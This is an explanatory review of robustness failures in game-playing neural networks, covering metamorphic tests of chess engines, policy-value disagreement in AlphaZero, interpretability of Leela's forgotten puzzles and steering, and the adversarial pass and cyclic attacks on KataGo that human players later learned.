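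*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) raises doubts about how much such tests reveal. The researchers repeated an earlier group's symmetry tests on Stockfish and reproduced the inconsistencies under the original conditions, which included randomly generated positions and a search only ten turns deep, five for each side. With 21,000 positions from real games and a depth of 20 turns, most of the inconsistencies disappeared. Those that remained arose mostly because reflecting the board changes the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves, which changes the lines it searches. The researchers conclude that this is "not a bug, but a feature" of how chess engines search.

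That explanation can't account for the failures of Leela's network at one visit, since there is no search to reorder. Most of the tests of Leela also used positions from master games. The criticism applies better to the artificial boards without pawns, where Leela had its highest failure rate.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar checks on six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's evaluations of a position and its rotated version were within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal. These are general-purpose models, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained to play chess.

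### When the policy and value networks disagree

With one visit, Leela's recommended move comes from the policy network and its evaluation from the value network. A sharp change in evaluation after the recommended move can therefore mean that the two networks are inconsistent. AlphaZero's training allows this because its loss function has separate terms for the policy and the value, but no term that keeps them consistent with each other.

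Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied the problem in games small enough to solve exactly. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its value network with the true result of every legal position. With search, the program played perfectly, but its value network was wrong in many positions and sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won position. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In many of these cases, the policy network still picked the winning move.

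To measure disagreement, they converted the value network's estimates into move probabilities. If v_a is the estimated value after move a, then

π_v(a) = exp(v_a) / Σ_b exp(v_b).

They compared this with the program's usual move probabilities π_p using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ_a π_p(a) log(π_p(a) / π_v(a)).

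D is zero when the policy and the value estimates agree exactly, but it can be well above zero even when both are right. Suppose one move wins and four lose. Perfect value estimates give the winning move a probability of only 65%, because the values can't go above 1 or below −1. A perfect policy gives it 100%, so D is 0.43. D is useful for comparing networks, but it partly reflects how confident the policy is.

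The proposed remedy, called VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. During self-play, the program sometimes chooses its move using the value network instead of the search, which exposes disagreements between them. It also creates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies of each position, and adds to the training data the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's.

To test VISA-VIS on larger games, Grupen and colleagues made a trained AlphaZero play its least favoured moves and collected endgame positions that its value network misjudged. They found 10,241 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. VISA-VIS reduced the average squared error on these positions from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. D fell by 76% and 56.5%, respectively. These are large improvements, but the repaired value network still did worse on these positions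 than calling every one a draw, which would give an average squared error of at most 1.

More recent work also finds that AlphaZero is less accurate in positions unlike those in its usual games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared its Connect Four moves with those of a perfect solver. The program chose a best move 78.5% of the time in full games against itself, but only 58.9% of the time (33 of 56) in positions reached by random moves. The solver's scores favour faster wins, so some of the misses may be moves that still win, but more slowly. Adding the solver's answers to the training data raised the rates to 84.9% in full games and 76.8% in the random positions. This isn't possible in full-size chess or Go, which have no perfect solver.

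A more practical approach is to train the program on positions it misjudges. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restarted self-play from positions where the search's evaluations had differed most from the final result. On a 9-by-9 Go board, this raised an already strong program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, whereas continuing ordinary self-play brought no improvement. The method targets the kind of error that Grupen and colleagues found, but a higher win rate doesn't show that the program would withstand positions chosen to fool it.

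### Chess with unfamiliar pieces and rules

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that networks do not always fail when a position looks strange. They started with Ruoss and colleagues' data and removed every position that can arise only after a pawn's promotion, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on the remaining data to predict Stockfish's best move, then tested it on the kinds of positions they had removed and on stranger ones. The network could choose illegal moves.

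| Test positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned how the pieces move, and it solved unfamiliar puzzles almost as well as familiar ones. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing the king. The low score on starting positions is less informative, because many opening moves are about equally good and the network may have chosen a different one.

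Whole games were a harder test. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network played standard chess and both variants against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related engine for Horde. It finished third of the six players in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde.

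On Lichess, however, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. In Horde, the network's rating was only 1178. It still won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black in the tournament, although it had no information that Black's goal had changed.

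This is limited evidence about internal look-ahead. The researchers didn't examine the network's computations, so they can't say whether it failed to look ahead or looked ahead and misjudged the result. The network's standard rating also suggests that it was a much weaker player than the networks in which others have found look-ahead.

### Do positions that no real game would reach count?

A position is rare if it seldom appears in training, whether or not the network gets it wrong. Many adversarial positions are rare, but a network can handle most rare positions well, as the unfamiliar puzzles show. Tests on rare positions measure average performance, so they can miss the few positions that an attacker would look for. Fluri and colleagues' guided search found several times more large failures than random sampling of the same kind of board.

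Rare positions can cause errors even without an attacker. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran Go solvers on seven problems from a well-known book and found that the solvers misjudged rare patterns. Value errors tend to be largest in positions that training seldom visits, so these positions are also a good place to look for attacks.

Martin and colleagues argue that unrealistic positions are a poor guide for developers, because people use chess engines to analyse real games and fixing failures on other positions could distract from that. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) makes the opposite case, and tests language models on randomly placed pieces. Realistic positions have familiar pawn structures, so a model can often rely on memory. Breaking up those structures forces the model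 to calculate, although the resulting positions test tactics more than long-term strategy.

Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different questions. Any legal position is a fair test of whether a network has learned a general way of looking ahead. Search programs also run the network on many positions that neither player would allow in a real game, and errors there can affect the move the program chooses. But the most crowded boards in Mészáros and colleagues' test have 15 white knights, and a player can never have more than ten, so we can learn very little about chess from failures on them.

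Positions that mislead a program help predict whether it will lose games only if an opponent can bring them about. Wang and colleagues criticised Lan and colleagues' attack on this ground, since the program itself usually has to waste a turn for the altered positions to arise.

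## Can a chess network find the winning line and still play another move?

Lichess puzzles come from real games, so the objection about unreachable positions doesn't apply to them. Leela's policy network solves most of them, and Jenner and colleagues found its internal look-ahead by studying the ones it gets right. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles the same network gets wrong. In thousands of them, the winning move is the leading candidate partway through the network's computation, but the network plays a different move.

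### Reading a move from every layer

The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Its output stage normally receives only the activations after layer 14 and turns them into move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues instead fed it the activations from each earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. This gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

Each of Leela's layers adds its own contribution to the activations and then rescales them, so the output stage normally receives activations that have gone through every rescaling. The researchers therefore set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept the rescaling. They trained nothing new, whereas some versions of the technique train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final answer. That training would tend to hide any difference between the answer in the middle of the network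 and the one at the end.

To check that the readouts were meaningful, they turned each one into a separate player and held a tournament. The early readouts could play chess, though weakly. The readout after layer 0 had an Elo of 609. Elo rose to 993 by layer 5, increased slowly to 1117 by layer 11, and then climbed sharply to 1356, 1670 and 2268 over the last three layers. Bots using the same readouts on Lichess showed a similar pattern.

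The late layers also reorder the moves, rather than just strengthening an earlier choice. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the legal moves is only weakly related to the final ranking, although the early readouts are about as decisive as the later ones.

### A mate in two that fades

In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can give up the queen by capturing on f1 with check. White takes the queen, and a black rook gives checkmate on d1. Black can also capture on h2 with check, but this loses. The table shows the probability of each of three moves after some layers.

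| After layer | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen takes on h2 (loses) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.01% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 14 (final) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The 45.7% after layer 0 isn't evidence of look-ahead, because the early layers favour captures in general. The change at layer 12 is more interesting because the winning capture's probability rises there relative to the losing one's, and that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. When the researchers set that head's weight for this pair of squares to zero, the final probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. By layer 14, the network favours a queen retreat to the back rank.

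To collect more cases, Sandmann and colleagues applied much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles. They also required Leela to assign a probability above 50% to every later move of the solution once the earlier moves had been played, so that it clearly could find the rest of the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

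Forgetting is less common in ordinary puzzles than these numbers suggest. In an unfiltered set of 10,000, the network fails to solve 11.4%, or about 1,140. A rough calculation from the researchers' other figures suggests that about 450 of these failures are forgotten puzzles. In the other 690 or so, no single layer had the complete solution.

### Does the look-ahead still run?

The correct move could rank first at some layer by luck, or because it is a capture. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The network still gives the correct move some probability in its final output (median 15.9%), so they could measure whether disrupting the look-ahead lowers that probability further.

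When a chess network plays the wrong move in a puzzle, it has usually still found the winning line. In its middle and late layers, the landing squares of later moves in that line matter much more than unrelated squares, as they do in puzzles it solves. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of the same patches on random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

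Zeroing one attention weight in head L12H12, the one from the third move's square to the first move's square, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, zeroing that weight had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

In the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers had to tell the probe where the correct first move lands, since the network doesn't choose that move. Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the positions rather than weaker look-ahead.

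Even when look-ahead is present, the correct move may rank first for another reason. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, and cut the single weight in L12H12. The correct move then lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other weights instead. A head in layer 13 partly duplicates the work of L12H12, and cutting the matching weight there too raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. They don't establish how many of the forgotten puzzles the network had worked out, and in how many the correct move ranked first for cruder reasons.

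The value network gives another reason for caution. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network plays. This doesn't show that the network can find the correct move from the puzzle position, because the value network is evaluating a board where that move has already been played. In the puzzle position itself, its average estimate of the player's winning chance is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles.

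Sandmann and colleagues explain the 21.6% by averaging the values of the positions after each legal move, weighted by the policy:

V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) V(s after m)

Here, s is the position, π(m) is the probability of move m, and V is the chance that the player to move in s wins. The average is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate, so the value and policy outputs agree. More than half of this average comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9%.

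That agreement doesn't make the value estimate right, though. Leela plays its training games with search, which nearly always finds these wins, so an accurate value network should rate most of the positions as winning. Little of what the look-ahead computes about the sacrifice seems to reach the value output. Part of the network represents the winning line, but the final outputs give that line too little weight, so it is a little too strong to say that the network has solved the puzzle internally.

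### A preference for safe moves

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, meaning that the player's material drops below its starting level at some point. The filters favour sacrifices, so the network's chosen moves are better evidence than this figure. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

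Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers have a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they borrowed the handwritten scoring rules of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. These rules give separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. If c(s) is the score for one feature in position s, then layer ℓ's preference for that feature is

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) [c(s after m) − c(s)],

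where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 30% to a move that worsens it by 0.1. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11 pawns.

Across 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

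This is only a correlation, and late layers play better chess in many other ways too. So the researchers tried to push the network in the opposite direction, a method called steering. They worked out which small change in the activations would most increase the network's final preference for a feature, averaged that direction over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares, and added a multiple of it to the activations at every square:

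h′ = h + α N g / ‖g‖

h is the list of activations at a square after the chosen layer, and g is the average gradient of Δc for the full network, which gives the direction of the change. N is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength of the change. With α = −0.5, the activations move by half their typical size in the direction that reduces the feature's influence.

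Steering against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, after layer 13 with α = −0.5, gave the best results. On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. Excluding 53 puzzles that appear in both sets, the same setting recovered 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it. Steering in random directions helped much less.

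However, steering also led the network to solve 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles for which no layer had the full solution. By the rough calculation above, these make up nearly half of the 519 gains. Puzzles nearly always reward forcing play, so making the network more aggressive should help whether or not it had found the answer.

Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection by checking whether the features that steer best are simply those that mark captures, checks or sacrifices. Such features did steer somewhat better, but this explains only part of the effect. Three of the four safety-related features, those for threats on either side and for the enemy king's vulnerability, steered better than their link to these moves would predict.

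Steering the network much earlier, after layer 2, towards exposing the enemy king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 new errors. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. This fits the idea that steering weakens a late override, since a better calculation should have raised the probability in earlier layers.

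Steering the network towards aggression also causes new errors, and testing on puzzles understates the harm they do. In ordinary games the quiet move is often right, so the steering could do more harm than good.

### Is the training objective to blame?

Leela's policy network learns to imitate the share of visits a search gives each move. If that search also overlooked the sacrifices, the network would be accurately reproducing the search's mistakes. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle and recorded the target it would have given the network.

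On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and the correct move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The search would therefore nearly always have given the network the right training target. But these positions probably never came up in training, so the network had to extrapolate from positions in which caution usually works. For this reason, the researchers attribute the errors to how the network generalizes, not to the training objective.

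They also computed the policy term of the training loss for the last two layers. Lower numbers mean a closer match with the search.

| Puzzles | Loss after layer 13 | Loss after layer 14 (final) |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.72 | 2.22 |
| Solved | 1.03 | 0.52 |

On forgotten puzzles, the final layer moves the network away from its own training target. On solved puzzles, it moves the network closer.

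The training objective is still partly responsible, because it averages over self-play positions, and a habit that fails only in rare positions adds little to the average loss. One could test this directly by training the network on such positions and checking whether the override disappears without causing errors elsewhere.

In actual play, Leela's search usually corrects the policy's error. The next table shows how often the full program plays the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles, with its normal policy and with the policy read after layer 13. Both versions use the same value network.

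| Visits | Normal policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The 0% is true by definition, since a forgotten puzzle is one that the network alone gets wrong. The normal policy does only slightly better with 32 visits than the layer 13 policy does with 8. The search can recover because the value network usually rates the position as winning once the search has tried the right move, but the search takes longer to try a move with a low policy probability.

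### How far the result reaches

The final layer looks harmful here partly because of how the researchers chose the puzzles: it gets every forgotten puzzle wrong and every solved puzzle right. A fairer comparison combines the two filtered sets, where the final layer loses the correct move in about 3,800 puzzles in which that move led after layer 13, and finds it in about 5,500 in which it did not. The layer also adds about 600 Elo in whole games, so removing it would be a poor fix.

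The late layers can also promote a sacrifice. In another example from Sandmann and colleagues, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving checkmate with a rook. A tempting queen check is the top move after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move is on top after layer 12 with 51.7%. The last two layers raise the knight sacrifice from 28.0% to 87.5%. A general bias against risk therefore can't fully explain the late layers' effect, and the researchers don't claim to know how the network implements the preference.

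Stockfish's features are also only stand-ins for whatever the network represents. They score a position one move ahead, and the network may not represent "opponent's threats" separately. The interpretation is more plausible because several related features give similar results, and because Lin and colleagues traced a newer Leela network's missed mate in one to features that overweighted defence.

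Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in all the other Leela networks they examined, which differ in width, depth and training. But they ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one network, so the evidence about what causes forgetting covers fewer networks than the evidence that it happens.

### Three kinds of failure

A network that misses a winning line may not have looked ahead, may have looked ahead but got the line wrong, or may have represented the right line but played another move. We can't tell which happened from the move alone, but the remedies differ.

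If look-ahead is absent, probes should fail to find the future moves, and patching the squares of those moves should have little effect. Look-ahead is probably absent in some positions, since Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead depends strongly on the type of position. The Sokoban network whose path signal dies out in long corridors is a clearer case. Such a network needs more capacity for planning, or training on longer problems.

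Wrong look-ahead is harder to detect. The probes and patches test for the correct line, so a network that follows a mistaken line can look like one that doesn't look ahead at all. A network can also reach the right position in its calculation and misjudge it. Similarly, in most of the 49 forgotten puzzles where even the training search missed the solution, the value network rates the position after the correct move as losing. Wang and colleagues also attribute KataGo's losses against the cyclic attack to a weakness in the network itself. More search helps less with this kind of failure, because the search relies on the same faulty judgment.

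Forgotten puzzles are the best evidence that a network can look ahead correctly and then override the result. In these puzzles, the network already contains the useful information, and steering or a modest amount of search can often recover it.

### Hard puzzles and deliberate attacks

Sandmann and colleagues describe puzzles as adversarial by construction, because the winning move tends to conflict with cautious habits. These puzzles are adversarial only in a loose sense, since nobody designed them to fool Leela. The researchers sorted a fixed collection and kept the puzzles it failed. An attacker who searches for positions that fool Leela might find more frequent or more severe failures.

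Lan and colleagues use a stricter definition of adversarial examples. They exclude a program's "blind spots" in famous Go problems because the winning moves are hard for people too and the program's mistakes look reasonable. By that standard, a deep sacrifice that Leela misses is just a hard puzzle, while a missed mate in two is closer to an adversarial example because many club players would find it.

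No published attack seems to target the look-ahead mechanism itself. Fluri and colleagues searched for positions where Leela's evaluations are inconsistent, and Lan and colleagues searched for blunders, but both used only the programs' outputs. The board edits used in patching come closer because they are chosen to disrupt information about future moves. But those edits also spoil the winning line, so changing the move is correct. An attack on look-ahead would have to keep the winning line intact while weakening the link between its later moves and its first, or find positions where the network's preference for safe play outweighs the winning line.

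## How do weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs?

The attackers that win whole games against strong Go programs are themselves programs, each of which learns by trial and error to beat one victim. An attacker plays only legal moves and is given no information about where the victim is weak. It doesn't target look-ahead or any other particular part of the victim's network.

### Humanoids and a copy of AlphaZero

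In an early example, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had learned physical games (*Adversarial Policies*, 2020). In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The attacker trained as the blocker hardly tried to block. It collapsed on the ground in an odd pose, and the runner often fell over too. The runner did better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so the blocker was winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in the way.

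Wang and colleagues point out that these victims were below human level and that small changes in their movements often made them fail. A Go program chooses among separate moves, so a slight disturbance has no effect unless it changes which move the program picks.

Timbers and colleagues applied the method to Go. They trained an approximate best response to a replica of AlphaZero to estimate how exploitable it was. This attacker won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits. But the replica was private and had never played a human. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman, so the result doesn't establish whether a clearly superhuman program could lose this way.

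KataGo is a better test because its strength is well established. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the network they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits. With 512 visits, its rating is over 600 Elo above the top human's.

### How the attacker trains

The attacker may run KataGo's network on any position but may not read its weights, although a real attacker could, since KataGo is open source. The victim is frozen, meaning it doesn't learn from its losses, as is true of most programs that people download and use.

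The adversary's network has the same general design as KataGo's, but running it once takes only about a fiftieth of the computation. Wang and colleagues start it with random settings and train it much as AlphaZero is trained, with three changes.

The adversary trains by playing against KataGo instead of against itself, a method called victim-play. It learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, since learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

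The second change is to the search. Ordinary MCTS uses one network to choose moves for both sides, which makes sense when a program plays a copy of itself. Here it would be a mistake, because the adversary wants to know what KataGo will do and not what a good player would do. On its own turns in the tree, the adversary picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + α p(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is move a's average value so far, p(a) is its probability from the adversary's policy network, n(a) is the number of positions searched after it, N is the sum of these counts over all moves, and α sets how much the search explores. On the victim's turns, the search instead samples a move from KataGo's own policy network.

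Suppose the adversary is considering a trap that wins if KataGo overlooks the one correct reply and loses otherwise. An ordinary search would find the correct reply and keep returning to it, so the trap's average value would fall towards −1. If KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of only 5%, the modified search follows it in about one walk out of twenty. The trap's average value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so the adversary plays it.

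This search treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the compute required by the number of visits KataGo uses. The simpler version worked well even against victims that searched, which suggests that KataGo's search often led to the same bad moves as its network alone.

The third change is a curriculum. A network with random settings would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little about winning, though it could still learn to predict details such as which player ends up owning each point. Wang and colleagues therefore started with weak victims. KataGo's developers have published the network at many stages of its training, so the adversary could begin with an early version and move to a later one each time it won more than half its games. For the cyclic attack, they began with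 a version as small as the adversary, moved through ten later versions, and then gradually increased the last one's search to 131,072 visits.

### Winning by passing

The first attack this training produced was the pass attack. The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters a few doomed stones around the rest, which KataGo controls. KataGo then passes as if it had already won, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary wins because the computer rules count the corner for it but don't count the territory around the doomed stones for KataGo.

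The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Some people objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality. Under human scoring, the scattered stones would not have counted, and KataGo would have won easily. KataGo also has optional features for playing under human customs, including one that encourages it to pass when the game looks finished. On this view, KataGo passed because it was following those customs.

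Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those features off, and that most of their games used a KataGo command that doesn't support them. The network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained on a mixture of rules in which these rules were at least as common as any others. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that they made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% including rule sets with small differences that shouldn't affect the attack. Wu also confirmed the weakness independently.

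The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake. A player who knows the rules blunders by ending a game while behind, especially when capturing a few helpless stones first would have won it. But the objection is right that the mistake reveals little about how well KataGo reads a position. KataGo ended the game without checking the score, and a human used to more forgiving rules could easily do the same.

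The researchers then blocked the attack with a fixed rule that limits when KataGo may pass, and the pass adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary the same way against this protected version, and it found a quite different attack.

### A ring of stones, from the opening to the capture

The cyclic attack does not depend on how anyone counts the score. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of game records, includes a game in which the adversary plays Black against the protected KataGo with 4,096 visits. It lasts 373 moves, and White, the superhuman program, loses by 108.5 points. The cyclic attack goes through these stages:

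1. Black plays what looks like a hopeless game. For most of a typical game, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99%.
2. Black builds a small group in an area where White is strong. White surrounds it, which is a normal way to kill a group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Black places stones around the outside of the ring. The ring is now surrounded in turn, and its remaining liberties are outside it or in the space it shares with the small group inside.
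4. White still has time to save the ring, for example by linking it to a group that is safely alive. A human would see the danger, but KataGo plays elsewhere while Black fills the ring's liberties.
5. KataGo's estimate collapses, often only one move before the capture. Black then fills the last liberty and takes the whole ring off the board.

Black captures 56 stones in this game and White captures three. When White loses a ring this large, it also loses the points the stones stood on and usually the surrounding area, so it can't recover. Play can continue for a while afterwards because the rule against early passing keeps KataGo from stopping. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's predictions did not, on average, become about as accurate as in ordinary self-play until 40 to 50 moves before the end.

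KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning doesn't always collapse smoothly. In one game that Wang and colleagues picked at random, the estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The adversary's estimate changed much more slowly and never came as close to certainty.

### How often it works, and what it costs

The table shows the adversary's results with 600 visits per move. Each percentage for the cyclic attack comes from at least 1,000 games.

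| Attack | KataGo's visits | Normal KataGo | KataGo with the passing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 (no search) | 99.9% | 0% |
| Cyclic | 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | 95.7% |

The adversary's results against KataGo at 4,096 visits are much stronger evidence than its perfect score against KataGo without search, where only the adversary was searching. At 4,096 visits, KataGo searches almost seven times as many positions as the adversary, uses a far larger network, and plays much better than any human. The adversary still won most of a small set of games when KataGo had ten million visits.

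The adversary wins because it has learned what KataGo gets wrong, not because it looks further ahead. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and extra search beyond that brought no benefit and may have hurt.

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14.0% of the computation used to train KataGo. The true share may be lower, because their figure for KataGo, 15,881 GPU-days, is a minimum estimate. Much of the adversary's computation was used late in training, when KataGo was searching heavily before each move. The adversary trained on about one million games, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. Against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits, a version of the adversary trained with 4.7% of KataGo's computation won 64.6% of its games, and one trained with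 7.6% won 94%.

The attack takes much less compute than training a rival to KataGo, but it is still difficult. The researchers also wrote several simple attacks by hand, and none worked well against the protected KataGo. The weakness was also not just left over from KataGo's early training. An adversary that beat the latest network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a very early one. A second adversary, trained to beat the very early network, did poorly against the two later ones. KataGo's weaknesses therefore changed as it improved, and the ones that self-play removed did not help predict the one that remained.

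KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness.

### Why amateurs beat the attacker

Human amateurs beat both adversaries. The researchers let anyone play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, and people new to the game beat it. The adversary has little skill beyond exploiting KataGo's particular mistake. In two of the displayed games where its attack failed against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it lost by 155.5 and 231.5 points on a board with 361 intersections.

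KataGo beats top professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary therefore wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go better. Rock-paper-scissors has the same circular pattern, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that in games like Go such circles should fade as players get stronger. Elo ratings rest on a similar assumption because they place every player on a single scale, so they can't describe a player who beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

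### The same weakness in other programs

The adversary also played two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without any further training. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

These scores are low, but a player who loses to amateurs should almost never beat a superhuman program. On the Elo scale, a 6.1% score corresponds to a gap of about 475 points, and the true gap in ordinary strength must be far greater. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and those predictions were often wrong.

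Wu tested the other programs more directly by setting up positions with rings of stones and checking what their networks predicted. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, all misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. Wu grants that some programs may happen to prefer moves that make a ring harder to form, but thinks the adversary's low win rates are probably due more to its having trained only against KataGo. Wu expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would likely beat that program consistently too.

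### People can learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. Playing on KGS under normal conditions, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

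In one case, Pelrine won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, meaning that the bot started with nine extra stones on the board. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. The researchers later pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who seemed to have done the same against several versions of KataGo. Other players have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

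These wins show that the attack is a general plan, not just a particular sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network. A fixed sequence would fail as soon as the program varied its play, and a person can't memorize enough sequences to beat several programs that choose their own moves. Pelrine learned to build a small group, let the program surround it, and then surround the stones around it. He learned this from game records alone, without access to the victim's network, so someone could develop an attack on an open program and use it against a closed one.

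Whether a human has really beaten KataGo this way depends partly on what counts as a human win. A program found the plan through a computationally intensive search that no person could have done. But chess professionals also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. The question hardly matters for judging KataGo, because the weakness exists no matter who discovered it.

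### Ke Jie and "playing dumb"

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who lost all three games of a 2017 match against AlphaGo, described such an attack during a livestream in August 2026. According to Sanyan Caijing's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said people can now beat even the strongest programs by "playing dumb". Researchers had used a very weak AI to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do it too. The human plays messy moves, and the program follows along and slowly loses, even with a nine-stone advantage. Ke called this a bug, not a matter of real strength.

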